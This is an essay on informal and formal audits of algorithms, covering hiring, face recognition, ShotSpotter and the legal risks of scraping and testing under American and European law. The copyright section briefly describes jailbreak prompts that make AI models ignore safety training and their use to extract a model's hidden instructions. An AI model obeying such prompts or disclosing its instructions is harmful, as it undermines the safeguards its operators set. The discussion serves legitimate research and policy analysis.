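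Bandy's criteria would have excluded most of the artists from his review anyway. He counted only academic papers, and rejected 12 for examining something around an algorithm, such as its input data, instead of the algorithm itself. His review is therefore a good guide to what academics called an audit, but not to everything they knew. It omits the researchers who faked traffic jams on Waze, probably because they worked in computer security. Its one study of maps is about how Google drew international borders.

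Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, repeated the review with papers published up to the end of 2024 and found 176 studies. They left out systems that the public can't use directly, such as police face recognition, so the two reviews are only roughly comparable. Recommender systems had risen from 13% of audits to 31%, but search still had the largest share, at 44%. There were now 13 audits of generative AI and five of TikTok. The audits were overwhelmingly Western. A hundred of the 176 used American data, and three quarters used English. None used Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers.

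Newer reviews find other gaps. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) covers audits of whole AI systems and reports that nearly two thirds of the documents proposed an auditing method instead of applying an existing one. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts 234 documented public-sector systems in Latin America and the Caribbean and finds almost no evaluation of them.

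Artists have not filled those gaps. The best-known works are about Google, Amazon, Twitter and other American companies, which academics were already testing. The artists asked different questions about them.

### Who got there first

| Case | Who found the problem first | What formal work had asked until then | What the informal work left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| False jams on traffic maps | Academics, from 2013 | Whether simulated cars could create a jam | Whether any driver changed route |
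| Disturbing children's videos | Journalists, shortly before Bridle | Nothing about YouTube in Bandy's 62 audits | How often children saw them |
| Errors in face analysis | Buolamwini, with a white mask | Nothing about face analysis in Bandy's 62 audits | How often detectors missed faces like Buolamwini's |
| Photographs in face datasets | Harvey and LaPlace | Whether programs made more errors for some groups | Users who published no papers |
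| Insulting labels in ImageNet | ImageNet's own team, on the public record | How well programs recognised objects | How many labels were offensive |
| Twitter's cropped photographs | Twitter users | Whether its search results and advertisements were skewed | The size of the racial gap |
| Shipt's pay cuts | Shipt workers | What prices websites charged shoppers | The pay of workers who sent no records |
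| Image generators that copy | Academics, in December 2022 | How often Stable Diffusion copied its training pictures | How many attempts each copy took |

Artists, users or workers were first in four of the eight cases, academics in three and journalists in one. Buolamwini, who is both an artist and an academic, could go in either of the first two groups. The table shows that informal auditors are sometimes first, and that they nearly always leave the counting to others. It can't show that they are usually first, because a different choice of eight cases would give different totals.

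### Taking the purpose as given

One possible reason for the gaps is that formal auditors test whether a system does its job and don't ask whether the job is worth doing. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a coin toss. A statistician can test whether the coin is fair, and a more suspicious one can watch the person who tosses it, but neither test shows whether a coin toss is a fair way to settle the matter.

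Pymetrics screens job applicants for employers by having them play games. An employer's best staff, usually 50 to 100 people, first play the same twelve games, and a program learns what distinguishes their play from other people's. It then recommends applicants who play in a similar way. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes an audit of the program that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues carried out in 2020 at the company's invitation. They did not investigate whether the games measure anything that matters at work, because as computer scientists they felt unqualified to judge, though a rejected applicant would probably want to know that first.

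Formal auditors may also assume that people use a product as its instructions recommend. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition program to compare photos of members of Congress with police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had kept the default setting, which reports matches with at least 80% confidence, instead of raising it to 99%. Vecchione and colleagues side with the ACLU. They argue that audits should test products as people actually use them, and that police departments are often careless with face recognition.

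But few of the cases in the table challenge a system's purpose. Crawford and Paglen did ask whether anybody should sort pictures of people into types. Shipt's workers did not object to a pay formula as such, since they wanted the old one back. Some academics are also more radical than the artists. Bandy thinks researchers should sometimes try to abolish an algorithm used in criminal justice instead of auditing and improving it.

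*Queering the Audits* (2026), in which queer participants examined four systems, gives this explanation better support. In all four, they traced harms to how the makers had defined the problem and collected the data. An auditor who tests only the finished program starts after both decisions have been made.

### Who sets the scope

A company that invites an audit can also exclude awkward questions from it. Wilson and colleagues agreed beforehand to accept Pymetrics's measure of fairness, the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Under this rule, the group with the lowest pass rate should pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. The auditors also agreed to check race and sex separately, not in combination.

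This matters because a program can pass both checks and still treat one group badly. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the program passes 50, 60, 60 and 40 of them. Men pass 55% of the time and women 50%, a ratio of 91%. White applicants also pass 55% of the time and Black applicants 50%, so that ratio is 91% too. But Black women pass only 67% as often as white women or Black men, well below four fifths. *Gender Shades* had found the highest error rates in this kind of combined group. Nobody outside Pymetrics knows whether its programs have the same problem.

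Within those limits, Wilson and colleagues were careful. They hid their tests from the company, took payment before delivering any results, and published the contract. They also tried to sneak biased data past the program's fairness checks, and failed. Pymetrics then advertised that outsiders had run "their own statistical tests". This was accurate but left out what the researchers had agreed not to test.

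HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, got much less scrutiny. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyse data or test the software. HireVue announced in January 2021 that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

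Accounts differ on who kept the audit so narrow. Geiger and colleagues write that HireVue did not let the auditors cover its most controversial features, such as facial analysis. HireVue told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that it had been open to any kind of audit and that ORCAA had asked to look at a single use. O'Neil said she couldn't comment.

HireVue's chief executive told VentureBeat, for *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, that the company had begun dropping facial analysis about a year earlier, after bad press and an internal review that found it added too little to justify the concern. Journalists and campaigners therefore seem to have had more effect on HireVue's most disputed feature than the audit did.

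Company control is a problem for hired auditors, but it can't explain much of what academics missed. Urman and colleagues found that platforms had led only three of 176 audits, and companies did not direct the other researchers to keep testing Google Search.

### Counting what is easy to count

Academics probably tested Google so often partly because it was easy. Bandy found that 30 of the 62 audits collected their data by direct scraping, and anyone can send Google a query without an account. Researchers make similar choices when they study people. Of the 38 audits in Urman and colleagues' review that considered gender, 32 divided everyone into men and women. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and most of the rest stopped at the interview invitation.

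New York City has written this preference for simple measures into law. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly "bias audit" showing how applicants of each sex and race fare. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The law does not require figures on age, disability or pregnancy. For tools that score applicants, employers report how many people in each group score above the median, which reveals very little about an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

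Many applicants also decline to give their race or sex. Another team had studied 13 of these reports, in which 96% of the ratios met the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that the tools could often be breaking the rule once the applicants who didn't give this information are included.

The law widened the scope of audits in one respect. HireVue said its 2023 audits under the New York rules would cover race and gender in combination, a comparison that Pymetrics's auditors had agreed to skip.

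Limited access explains well why formal audits missed what the Shipt workers found. The workers had their own pay records and academics didn't, so a researcher could hardly have started without them. But access doesn't explain why formal audits missed what MegaPixels found, because Harvey and LaPlace worked largely from published papers and a public search engine. Any computer scientist could have followed the same citations years earlier.

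### Who notices

People harmed by a fault may also spot it when a researcher wouldn't think to look. In *Feeling fixes*, Keyes and Austin, two trans researchers, investigated a dataset made at a university in North Carolina. It held more than a million images of 38 trans people, taken from YouTube videos in which they recorded the effects of hormone treatment. The team's leader had told journalists that the videos' licences allowed reuse and that distribution of the dataset had stopped in 2014. Keyes and Austin used a public records law to obtain about 90 emails, and followed the links to the videos. They found no videos with such a licence, and the dataset was still online without a password in April 2021.

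Being trans gave Keyes and Austin a strong reason to investigate, and they understood that people had made the videos to help one another. But journalists had been criticising the dataset since 2017, and anyone could have asked for the emails. Personal experience seems to have made them more persistent, which may be as useful as noticing things that others would miss.

The other cases are mixed. Buolamwini was almost bound to notice that the detector failed on her own face. Jillian York did not know that she was in a face dataset until Harvey told her. Colin Madland, who posted the first cropped picture on Twitter, was the white man the program had kept in the crop. Southen recognised Midjourney's film stills because he works in film. The couples who complained about Apple Card were affected by its credit limits, but they were apparently wrong about the reason.

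This explanation may become more important as chatbots adapt to each user. Researchers often test a chatbot by typing prompts as a typical user might. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that such tests can miss harms that arise from how people use a personalised system. If a chatbot behaves badly only after months of conversation with one person, that person may be the only one who can report it.

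### ShotSpotter and the open question

Geiger and colleagues think people expect the wrong thing from audits. Auditors usually try to settle what the French philosopher Bruno Latour called "matters of fact", such as whether a program makes more errors for women, and the answer is supposed to end the argument. Geiger and colleagues want audits to raise "matters of concern" as well, by helping the public keep asking what a system is for, who chose it and whether to have it at all.

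Their best example is ShotSpotter, a company that puts microphones in city neighbourhoods and alerts the police to sounds like gunfire. The company has claimed 97% accuracy, though it guaranteed only 80% in one city's contract. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, since testing the system by firing a gun in the street would be extremely dangerous. ShotSpotter offered the ACLU a confidential look at its source code but none of its data. The ACLU declined, partly because code without data wouldn't show how accurate the system is.

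In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, examined Chicago police records instead. Over 21 months, 86% of police responses to ShotSpotter alerts ended without a crime report. ShotSpotter paid for a reply, which argued that officers may find nothing even when somebody has fired a gun. That is true, so 86% is not the false alarm rate. But if 97 of every 100 alerts were real gunshots and only 14 led to a crime report, police filed no report for about six in seven real shootings. That is possible, but showing it would take data that ShotSpotter holds.

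Geiger and colleagues say that the two sides disagree about much more than accuracy. ShotSpotter rarely covers a whole city, and critics say its microphones bring extra police to poor and minority neighbourhoods, where the police record more crime, which then seems to justify still more policing. This argument is strong, and a low error rate would not refute it, because even perfectly accurate microphones could have the same effect.

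But a company can leave a question unanswered without much difficulty. Geiger and colleagues admit that the ShotSpotter audits brought no direct change, but count them as a success in building public accountability because the company's secrecy has motivated activists. It's hard to see how an audit could fail by this standard, since even a company's refusal to cooperate counts in the audit's favour.

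COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again, shows the same problem. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that makes COMPAS replied that its scores predicted rearrest equally well for both groups. Researchers then showed that no program can generally be fair by both measures when the groups' rearrest rates differ. Computer scientists wrote many papers about this, and courts kept using COMPAS.

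A firm number is harder for a company to ignore than an open question, because an open question leaves the company plausible deniability. O'Neil told The Markup that companies' lawyers often advise against hiring her because, if she found a fault they couldn't fix, they would have "lost plausible deniability". Geiger and colleagues expect some readers to complain that public debate is slower than a standard test, and reply that the slowness is the point. That is a good answer when a city is deciding whether to buy a system, but once the microphones are installed, delay benefits the company.

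Still, HireVue's press release shows that a company can also use a narrow fact to avoid scrutiny. The Chicago study is a better model than either extreme because it produced a figure the company had to respond to and left the debate about policing open.

### The works nobody remembers

All these comparisons rest on famous cases, which are a biased sample. Suppose 100 artists test automated systems and ten find a real fault. Journalists write about eight of those ten works and only two of the other 90. Someone who relied on the news would think that artists find real faults 80% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

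Nobody has counted the informal audits that found nothing or were mistaken. The Twitter user's 92 trials, in which the program favoured Black faces, are among the few that clearly contradicted a popular complaint. They were much less famous than the picture of Mitch McConnell.

Formal audits have a milder version of this problem. Bandy warns that auditors can almost always find some measure that makes a system look bad. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. But academics do publish disappointing results. Several studies Bandy reviewed looked for echo chambers in news recommendations and found little sign of them.

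The public may also hear too little about formal audits that worked. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that when a company audits a product thoroughly before release, it often fixes the faults before anyone outside learns of them. An artist's success is public almost by definition, so comparing famous works with published audits probably makes the artists look better than they should.

A proper count would need several things:

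1. **A list that doesn't depend on fame.** Every work that a festival or funder commissioned over ten years would do, because the curators chose most of them before anyone knew the results.
2. **A written claim for each work.** "Midjourney can copy a film still" and "Midjourney often copies film stills" need different evidence, so somebody would have to decide which claim the artist made before checking it.
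3. **An independent check.** Where possible, somebody other than the artist or the company would repeat the test, with a baseline for comparison.
4. **A way to judge works that found nothing.** An artist who tries something 20 times without a failure can rule out a failure rate above about 14%, but not one of 5%.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports no measurable bias in a set of AI models. It recommends that audits of this kind state how much a model's answers vary by chance and how small a difference the test could have detected. Without those two figures, readers can't tell whether a finding of no bias means that the system is fair or that the test was too weak.

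Many works would fail at the third step. The image generator that produced Loab is unidentified, Gmail no longer scans messages to choose advertisements, and practitioners of tactical media often meant to leave nothing behind. A count would have to list such works separately as impossible to check, and they might well outnumber both the works that were right and the works that were wrong.

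## How has legal risk shaped what gets made?

Some tests were never run, and so left no record, because people feared the legal consequences. Scraping and sock puppets usually break the rules of the websites they target, and for years American law seemed to make that a crime. Judges have since reduced the risk, and European law now gives some researchers a right to data. But the best-documented damage to this kind of work came from letters, a police search and closed accounts, and no court ever decided whether the people targeted had broken the law.

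### Is it a crime to break a website's rules?

In 2011 the artist Kyle McDonald installed a program on display computers in Apple shops in New York. Every minute it took a picture through the computer's camera, and if it detected a face, it sent the picture to McDonald. He published the results as *People Staring at Computers* and briefly showed them to customers on the shops' screens. He said he had asked guards for permission to take photographs, but that didn't cover installing software. The US Secret Service, which investigates computer crime, searched his home and took his computers, but prosecutors never charged him.

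The agents were investigating a possible breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The act makes it a crime to get information from a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding the authorisation one has, and it covers practically every computer on the internet. Congress meant it to target break-ins, but if a website's terms of service decide who is authorised, anyone who creates a fake account on a site that bans false names may be committing a crime.

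Christian Sandvig, who had helped set out the five kinds of algorithm audit in 2014, sued the government over this in 2016 with three other researchers and a journalism organisation. Two of the researchers, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to post fictitious jobs on recruitment sites, create fictitious applicants, and see whether the sites ranked them differently by race, gender or age. This would break the rules of LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo. Each profile would state that the person was not real, so that nobody's time was wasted. The notice could affect a ranking, but every profile would carry one, so comparisons between them would still be fair.

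Their case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, ended in March 2020 with a ruling that the plan was not a crime. The judge compared the CFAA to trespass law and reasoned that a page of terms, unlike a password, is not a barrier that people need permission to pass. The terms are long, companies can change them at will, and enforcing them through criminal law would risk turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Because the plan was legal, the judge did not have to decide whether the researchers had a free speech right to carry it out.

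The law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out that the ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. But in June 2021 the US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States*. It reversed the conviction of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for an improper purpose in a database he was allowed to use. The court described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it, and the reason for entering doesn't matter. Otherwise, the justices wrote, the act might make criminals of people who use a pseudonym on Facebook.

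However, the court left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. In *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, the security expert Schneier (2021) welcomed the ruling but found the footnote confusing, because he thought the court had just answered that question. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an essay for lawyers, says it is also unclear whether a company can close a gate by sending a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop. Its author, who routinely uses such research methods and has taught them to scores of students, finds less to worry about since the ruling.

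A person who scrapes a public website is in a fairly secure legal position until the company writes to object, and in a less certain one afterwards. A letter can therefore make it riskier to continue even if the company has a weak case.

McDonald would have a better argument today than in 2011 that he was allowed to use Apple's display computers, because Apple had invited the public to use them. Installing a program that sends out pictures of strangers would still be much harder to defend than reading a public web page.

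### What does a broken promise cost?

A company can also sue for breach of contract, and scrapers have fared worse against these claims. LinkedIn objected when the analytics firm hiQ Labs copied its public profiles. According to Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022), hiQ won on the question of whether copying public pages counted as unauthorised access under the CFAA. But in November 2022 a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*, calls the ruling mixed because the judge left key questions about the contract undecided. A month later hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

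A bill of that size would bankrupt most artists. But hiQ was a business and agreed to the figure in a settlement, so the case sets no precedent and is little guide to what a court would award against someone who had made no money from the data. The dispute also involved fake accounts, so anyone using sock puppets could face similar claims.

X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit that publishes reports on harmful posts, concerned work much closer to that of artists and activists. In February 2023 CCDH reported that ten accounts Elon Musk had let back onto Twitter would earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising. It had collected the accounts' tweets with a scraping tool, which it named in the report. Twitter's terms "expressly prohibited" scraping without its consent. The company, by then renamed X, sued that July for "at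 least tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024) dismissed the case. The judge, Charles Breyer, did not rule that CCDH was free to scrape. He found that X could not recover the money it was asking for, even if CCDH had broken the contract:

1. A company can recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. CCDH accepted the terms in 2019, when nobody could have known that Musk would buy Twitter and restore the banned accounts.
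2. The loss came from what CCDH published, not from the scraping. X's lawyers conceded that if CCDH had scraped the site and said nothing, there would have been no damages.
3. A company that wants compensation for harmful speech has to sue for defamation, which has stricter rules of proof, and X had not done so.

This is good protection for anyone who publishes embarrassing findings, but it doesn't cover costs they would have caused even without publishing. Breyer contrasted the case with one in which anti-abortion activists used false identities to get into Planned Parenthood's conferences and secretly recorded its staff. The activists had to pay for Planned Parenthood's extra security, because it would have needed that whether or not they published the videos. By the same reasoning, a platform might recover what it spent on finding and removing an artist's fake accounts, but not the advertising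 it lost when the artist exhibited the results.

X's lawyer had argued that the case was about users' privacy. Breyer replied that it was "impossible" to read the complaint without seeing that X cared far more about CCDH's speech, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*. X had also accused CCDH of breaking the CFAA by using another organisation's login to a service that analyses tweets. That claim also failed because X did not adequately show a loss, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that supported CCDH.

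X appealed. The appeal judges appeared sceptical of its case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. Their questions don't decide the appeal, and they could still rule differently from the lower court.

In May 2024 X lost a different scraping suit, partly on copyright grounds, as Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reports. Users own the copyright in their posts, so the judge would not let X use its terms of service to control who copied them. This reasoning could help other scrapers, but not someone accused of creating fake accounts.

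### Copyright and tests of AI

Section 1201 of American copyright law forbids people from bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. According to the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show it is "more likely than not" that the ban will hinder lawful uses over the next three years.

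In the 2024 DMCA rulemaking, supporters asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI and for sharing the results and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Other supporters wanted it to cover research into harmful, sexually explicit and copyright-infringing outputs. The Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Library of Congress agreed, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

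The refusal sounds like a defeat for outside testing. But the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives a reassuring reason for it, which is that the ban probably doesn't apply to the usual tests in the first place:

- **Opening a new account after a ban.** Someone who signs in with a valid new account has not got round a lock.
- **Dealing with rate limits.** Companies cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, and researchers can simply slow down.
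- **Writing jailbreak prompts.** These are requests worded to make an AI model ignore its safety training. The model processes them like any other request, so nothing has been bypassed or switched off.

The Office worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that people without one were breaking the law. The concern is sensible, because an exemption for "research" might have left an artist worse off than no exemption at all if a company argued that the artist didn't qualify.

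The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, agreed with most of the Copyright Office's opinion. But it thought that a researcher who uses a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions bypasses a digital lock. A company suing over this could cite that view against the Copyright Office's, and a court could still disagree with the Copyright Office.

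### Four projects that companies objected to

Companies often stop projects without going to court. Paolo Cirio and Alessandro Ludovico, who had worked on *Google Will Eat Itself* and *Amazon Noir*, launched *Face to Facebook* in February 2011. They said they had copied a million public Facebook profiles. A program sorted the portraits by facial expression, and the artists put some of them, with names, on a fake dating site called Lovely Faces. Facebook's lawyers demanded that they stop, and the site was offline within days without anyone suing.

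The work showed that Facebook had not prevented a program from copying profiles in bulk, but it offended many people who had done nothing except make a profile public. Copying one profile and blurring the face would have offended far fewer people, but it would not have shown the scale of the problem or made the news.

New York University's Ad Observatory was a much more careful project. To study political advertising, Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues wrote a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed to volunteers, along with the reasons it gave. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020 and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, which cut them off from its public archive of advertisements and interrupted much of their work.

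Facebook said it had closed the accounts to protect people's privacy, in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. An FTC official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the order had not required the closures. It also complained that the extension collected information about people who had not consented. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already on their advertisements.

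The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch had volunteers install a similar extension to record which posts Instagram put in their feeds. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin, which Facebook, Instagram's owner, disputed. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and raised concerns about data protection. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of more formal action, though Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue. In July AlgorithmWatch shut the project down and deleted the data because it did not think it could afford to fight such a large company.

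Whichever side's account of the meeting is accurate, deleting the data protected the volunteers but also made it impossible to check whether AlgorithmWatch was right about bare skin.

DeFlock is a public map, started by the software developer Will Freeman, on which volunteers record the positions of cameras that read number plates. In January 2025 Flock Safety, which makes many of these cameras, demanded that Freeman change the name, saying it damaged the company's trademark. EFF replied on Freeman's behalf that trademark law does not stop people from naming a critical, non-commercial website after the company it criticises. Freeman kept both the name and the map.

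The map counts cameras but doesn't test whether they read number plates correctly, so it is only a borderline informal audit. The case does show how much depends on having a lawyer. Flock's claim was weak, but someone who had to pay a lawyer to learn that might well have decided it was cheaper to change the name. DeFlock also had less to lose than AlgorithmWatch, because its volunteers can see the cameras from the street and didn't need an account with Flock.

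### Europe's rules

In the European Union, a person's name and face are personal data even if they are on a public website, so an artist who scrapes profiles needs a legal justification. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires each country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including artistic expression. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the arts. But each country writes its own exemptions, so a website that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another where people can also view it. The Swiss prosecutor who did not prosecute the makers of Random Darknet Shopper considered the value of public debate, but Switzerland is not in the EU, and that case concerned drugs in a gallery rather than personal data.

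The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers researchers something that American law does not. Article 40 obliges the largest platforms and search engines to share data with people studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights. There are two ways to get it:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform must share | Data already accessible on its site, where technically possible in real time | Data the public cannot see |
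| Who decides first | The platform | A national regulator |
| Must the applicant belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| Other conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, and a request no larger than the research needs | The same, plus a promise to publish the results free of charge |

An artist without an institution cannot get internal data this way unless a university takes part. But the rules on public data do not require anyone to belong to a research organisation, and they list researchers at non-profit organisations as an example, so an independent artist could qualify in principle.

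In practice, an artist would struggle to get access to the data. Applicants have to show that they will keep it secure, which is difficult for somebody working from a studio. Selling the finished piece through a gallery might cast doubt on the artist's independence from commercial interests. The artist also has to use the data solely for research into systemic risks, and a platform could argue that an exhibition doesn't count as research. The safest course would be to publish the research first and make the artwork from the published results.

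Even a successful applicant would not get everything an informal audit needs. Public data include what people posted, but not what the recommender system showed a particular person. Article 40 also does not give anyone permission to create fictitious users.

Platforms have resisted even the modest duty to share public data with researchers. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made requesting such data too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One breach was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that banned even eligible researchers from scraping. X had relied on a very similar clause against CCDH in California. The fine also covered other breaches, including misleading blue ticks, so the total doesn't show how much was for obstructing researchers.

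### Working around the risk

People who test automated systems have found several ways to lower their legal risk, and each one weakens the evidence in some way.

| Choice | How it lowers the risk | What it costs in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers run a browser tool | Nobody invents a user, and the volunteers agree to share their feeds | Volunteers are not typical users, and nobody controls what they do |
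| People request their own data | The GDPR gives them a right to it | The company prepares the records, and few people ask |
| A short run | The work is over before the lawyers write | Nobody can follow changes or repeat the test |
| Anonymity | The company has no one to sue | Nobody can question the makers or check their interests |
| A museum or university partner | The partner may have lawyers and an ethics board | The partner may prefer safe questions, or give in to pressure |
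| Testing a copy | The company's live system is not involved | The live system may behave differently |

Browser tools are probably the best compromise for studying recommendations. Mozilla showed in its experiment on YouTube's buttons that random assignment can fix much of the weakness in volunteers' data. But Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who used such a tool, so these tools offer only partial legal protection.

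Requests for one's own data work best when the question is about one person. In 2017, the journalist Judith Duportail used European law to get hundreds of pages of her records from the dating app Tinder. The records showed how much data the company had kept about her, but not how it decided whom to show her. Shipt's workers learned more from their own pay records because they could check them against the old pay formula.

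Europeans can demand records from companies, but the American artists and activists who tested companies' systems had no comparable right under federal law, so they more often had to scrape data or take screenshots. This might explain some differences between American and European methods, but there are too few well-known works to tell.

A short project can end before anyone has time to write a legal letter. This suits works such as the salt circle, which exist mainly as a video, but it is a poor way to study a system that changes. Faddoul and colleagues saw the share of conspiracy videos on YouTube fall and partly recover only because they kept recording for 15 months. Someone who collected recommendations for only one week in June 2019 would have recorded the share at its lowest.

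Anonymity helped Safe Street Rebel's members put cones on robotaxis. It also made their accounts harder to verify, but reporters made up for much of that by watching them place the cones. This is a good solution because the public doesn't need to know a protester's name if an independent witness has seen the car stop. A witness would be harder to arrange for a test run on somebody's laptop.

University partners provide lawyers but also impose rules. Wilson and Mislove had approval from their university's ethics board for studies of this kind, which a lone artist would not need and could not easily get. An institutional partner makes it easier to answer a legal threat but does not prevent one. Edelson lost her accounts despite working at a respected institution, and the Kunst Halle St. Gallen could not stop the prosecutor from seizing the Random Darknet Shopper.

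Testing a copy of a system is legally safest for the artist or activist, and it sometimes produces better evidence, as it did in Twitter's bias contest. A copy becomes a problem when people use it to make claims about a different system, as some journalists did with ImageNet Roulette.

It's easy to exaggerate how much the law explains these choices. In the 1990s, Critical Art Ensemble were praising works that end themselves, for artistic and political reasons. Simon Weckert kept the date of his traffic jam secret to protect his friends' Google accounts, not to avoid a lawsuit. Crawford and Paglen trained their own classifier to show what was in a dataset. Makers rarely explain which methods they rejected, so in most cases nobody can tell legal caution from taste or a small budget.

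### The people in the pictures

These works can also harm the people whose images they use. The shoppers McDonald photographed had not agreed to appear in an artwork, and neither had the people on Lovely Faces. A woman who found her portrait on a dating site she had never joined would have had good reason to be angry with the artists as well as with Facebook. Lyons likewise objected that Crawford and Paglen had exhibited the Japanese volunteers' faces without their consent.

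Facebook also had a real reason to worry about tools that collect data through volunteers. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which became public in 2018, a university researcher used a personality quiz to gather information about the people who took it and their friends, and that information ended up with a political consultancy. The friends had never agreed to any of this. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers could likewise agree to share their own feeds, but they couldn't consent for the people whose posts appeared there.

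A company's duty to protect privacy is a good reason to inspect a tool before allowing it, to make its owners remove names, and to punish them if they leak data. It is a much weaker reason to shut down a tool without showing that it mishandled personal data. Breyer did not believe X's privacy argument, and the FTC objected when Facebook tried to use the agency's order as a justification. Both companies were objecting to research that had embarrassed them or might do so.

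But the next privacy complaint may be genuine. Artists can give companies much less to complain about by collecting only the data the test needs, blurring faces and publishing totals. These steps barely weaken the evidence for a claim about a system's behaviour, because nobody needs to identify the people pictured.

### Who was actually deterred?

Claims of a "chilling effect" are common in this field, meaning that fear of the law stops people from doing lawful things. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

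AlgorithmWatch is the clearest case. It stopped a working project and destroyed the data after Facebook objected. The Ad Observatory is nearly as clear, though Facebook's control over accounts harmed that project, rather than fear of legal action. *Face to Facebook* also came down after a legal threat, but a fake dating site that used strangers' portraits might not have lasted long anyway.

The evidence about American criminal law is more mixed. In Sandvig's case, the government pointed out that researchers had testified that they did not fear prosecution and had already done this kind of work. Mislove said that the risk to his students weighed heavily on him. A Justice Department official said it was not "impossible" for prosecutors to bring such a case, although he did not expect them to. The judge found the threat real enough to hear the case, but there is little sign that it had stopped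 these researchers. It may have done more to deter students, or artists without a university's support, who did not testify.

The case that copyright law deters tests of AI is weaker still. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) argued to the Copyright Office that the large number of people who had signed an appeal for legal protection showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures show that people are worried, but they don't show that anyone has abandoned research. The Copyright Office looked for studies that someone had dropped or cut short because of section 1201 and found none.

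Asking for one example of an abandoned study was not unreasonable. Supporters might answer that a study nobody ran leaves no trace, but a researcher who gives up an idea has broken no law and can safely describe it.

The Office found that account suspensions had limited research. A paper on jailbreak prompts reported only a small test of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. Its main study left Ernie out, partly because of the suspensions and partly because the chatbot worked best in Chinese. Southen also lost several Midjourney accounts but kept opening new ones until he had finished testing. A rule against suing testers would not have helped in either case unless it also protected their accounts.

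Threats can also backfire by publicizing the work. Cirio and Ludovico proudly list the lawsuit threats among the results of *Face to Facebook*, and Freeman published Flock's letter. Many people must have heard of *People Staring at Computers* only because of the Secret Service. These examples may make legal threats look like better publicity than they usually are, because we know only about the ones that makers made public. A maker who received a letter, took down the work and told nobody would not appear on any list. The makers who went public may also have been the ones with lawyers, supporters or less to lose.

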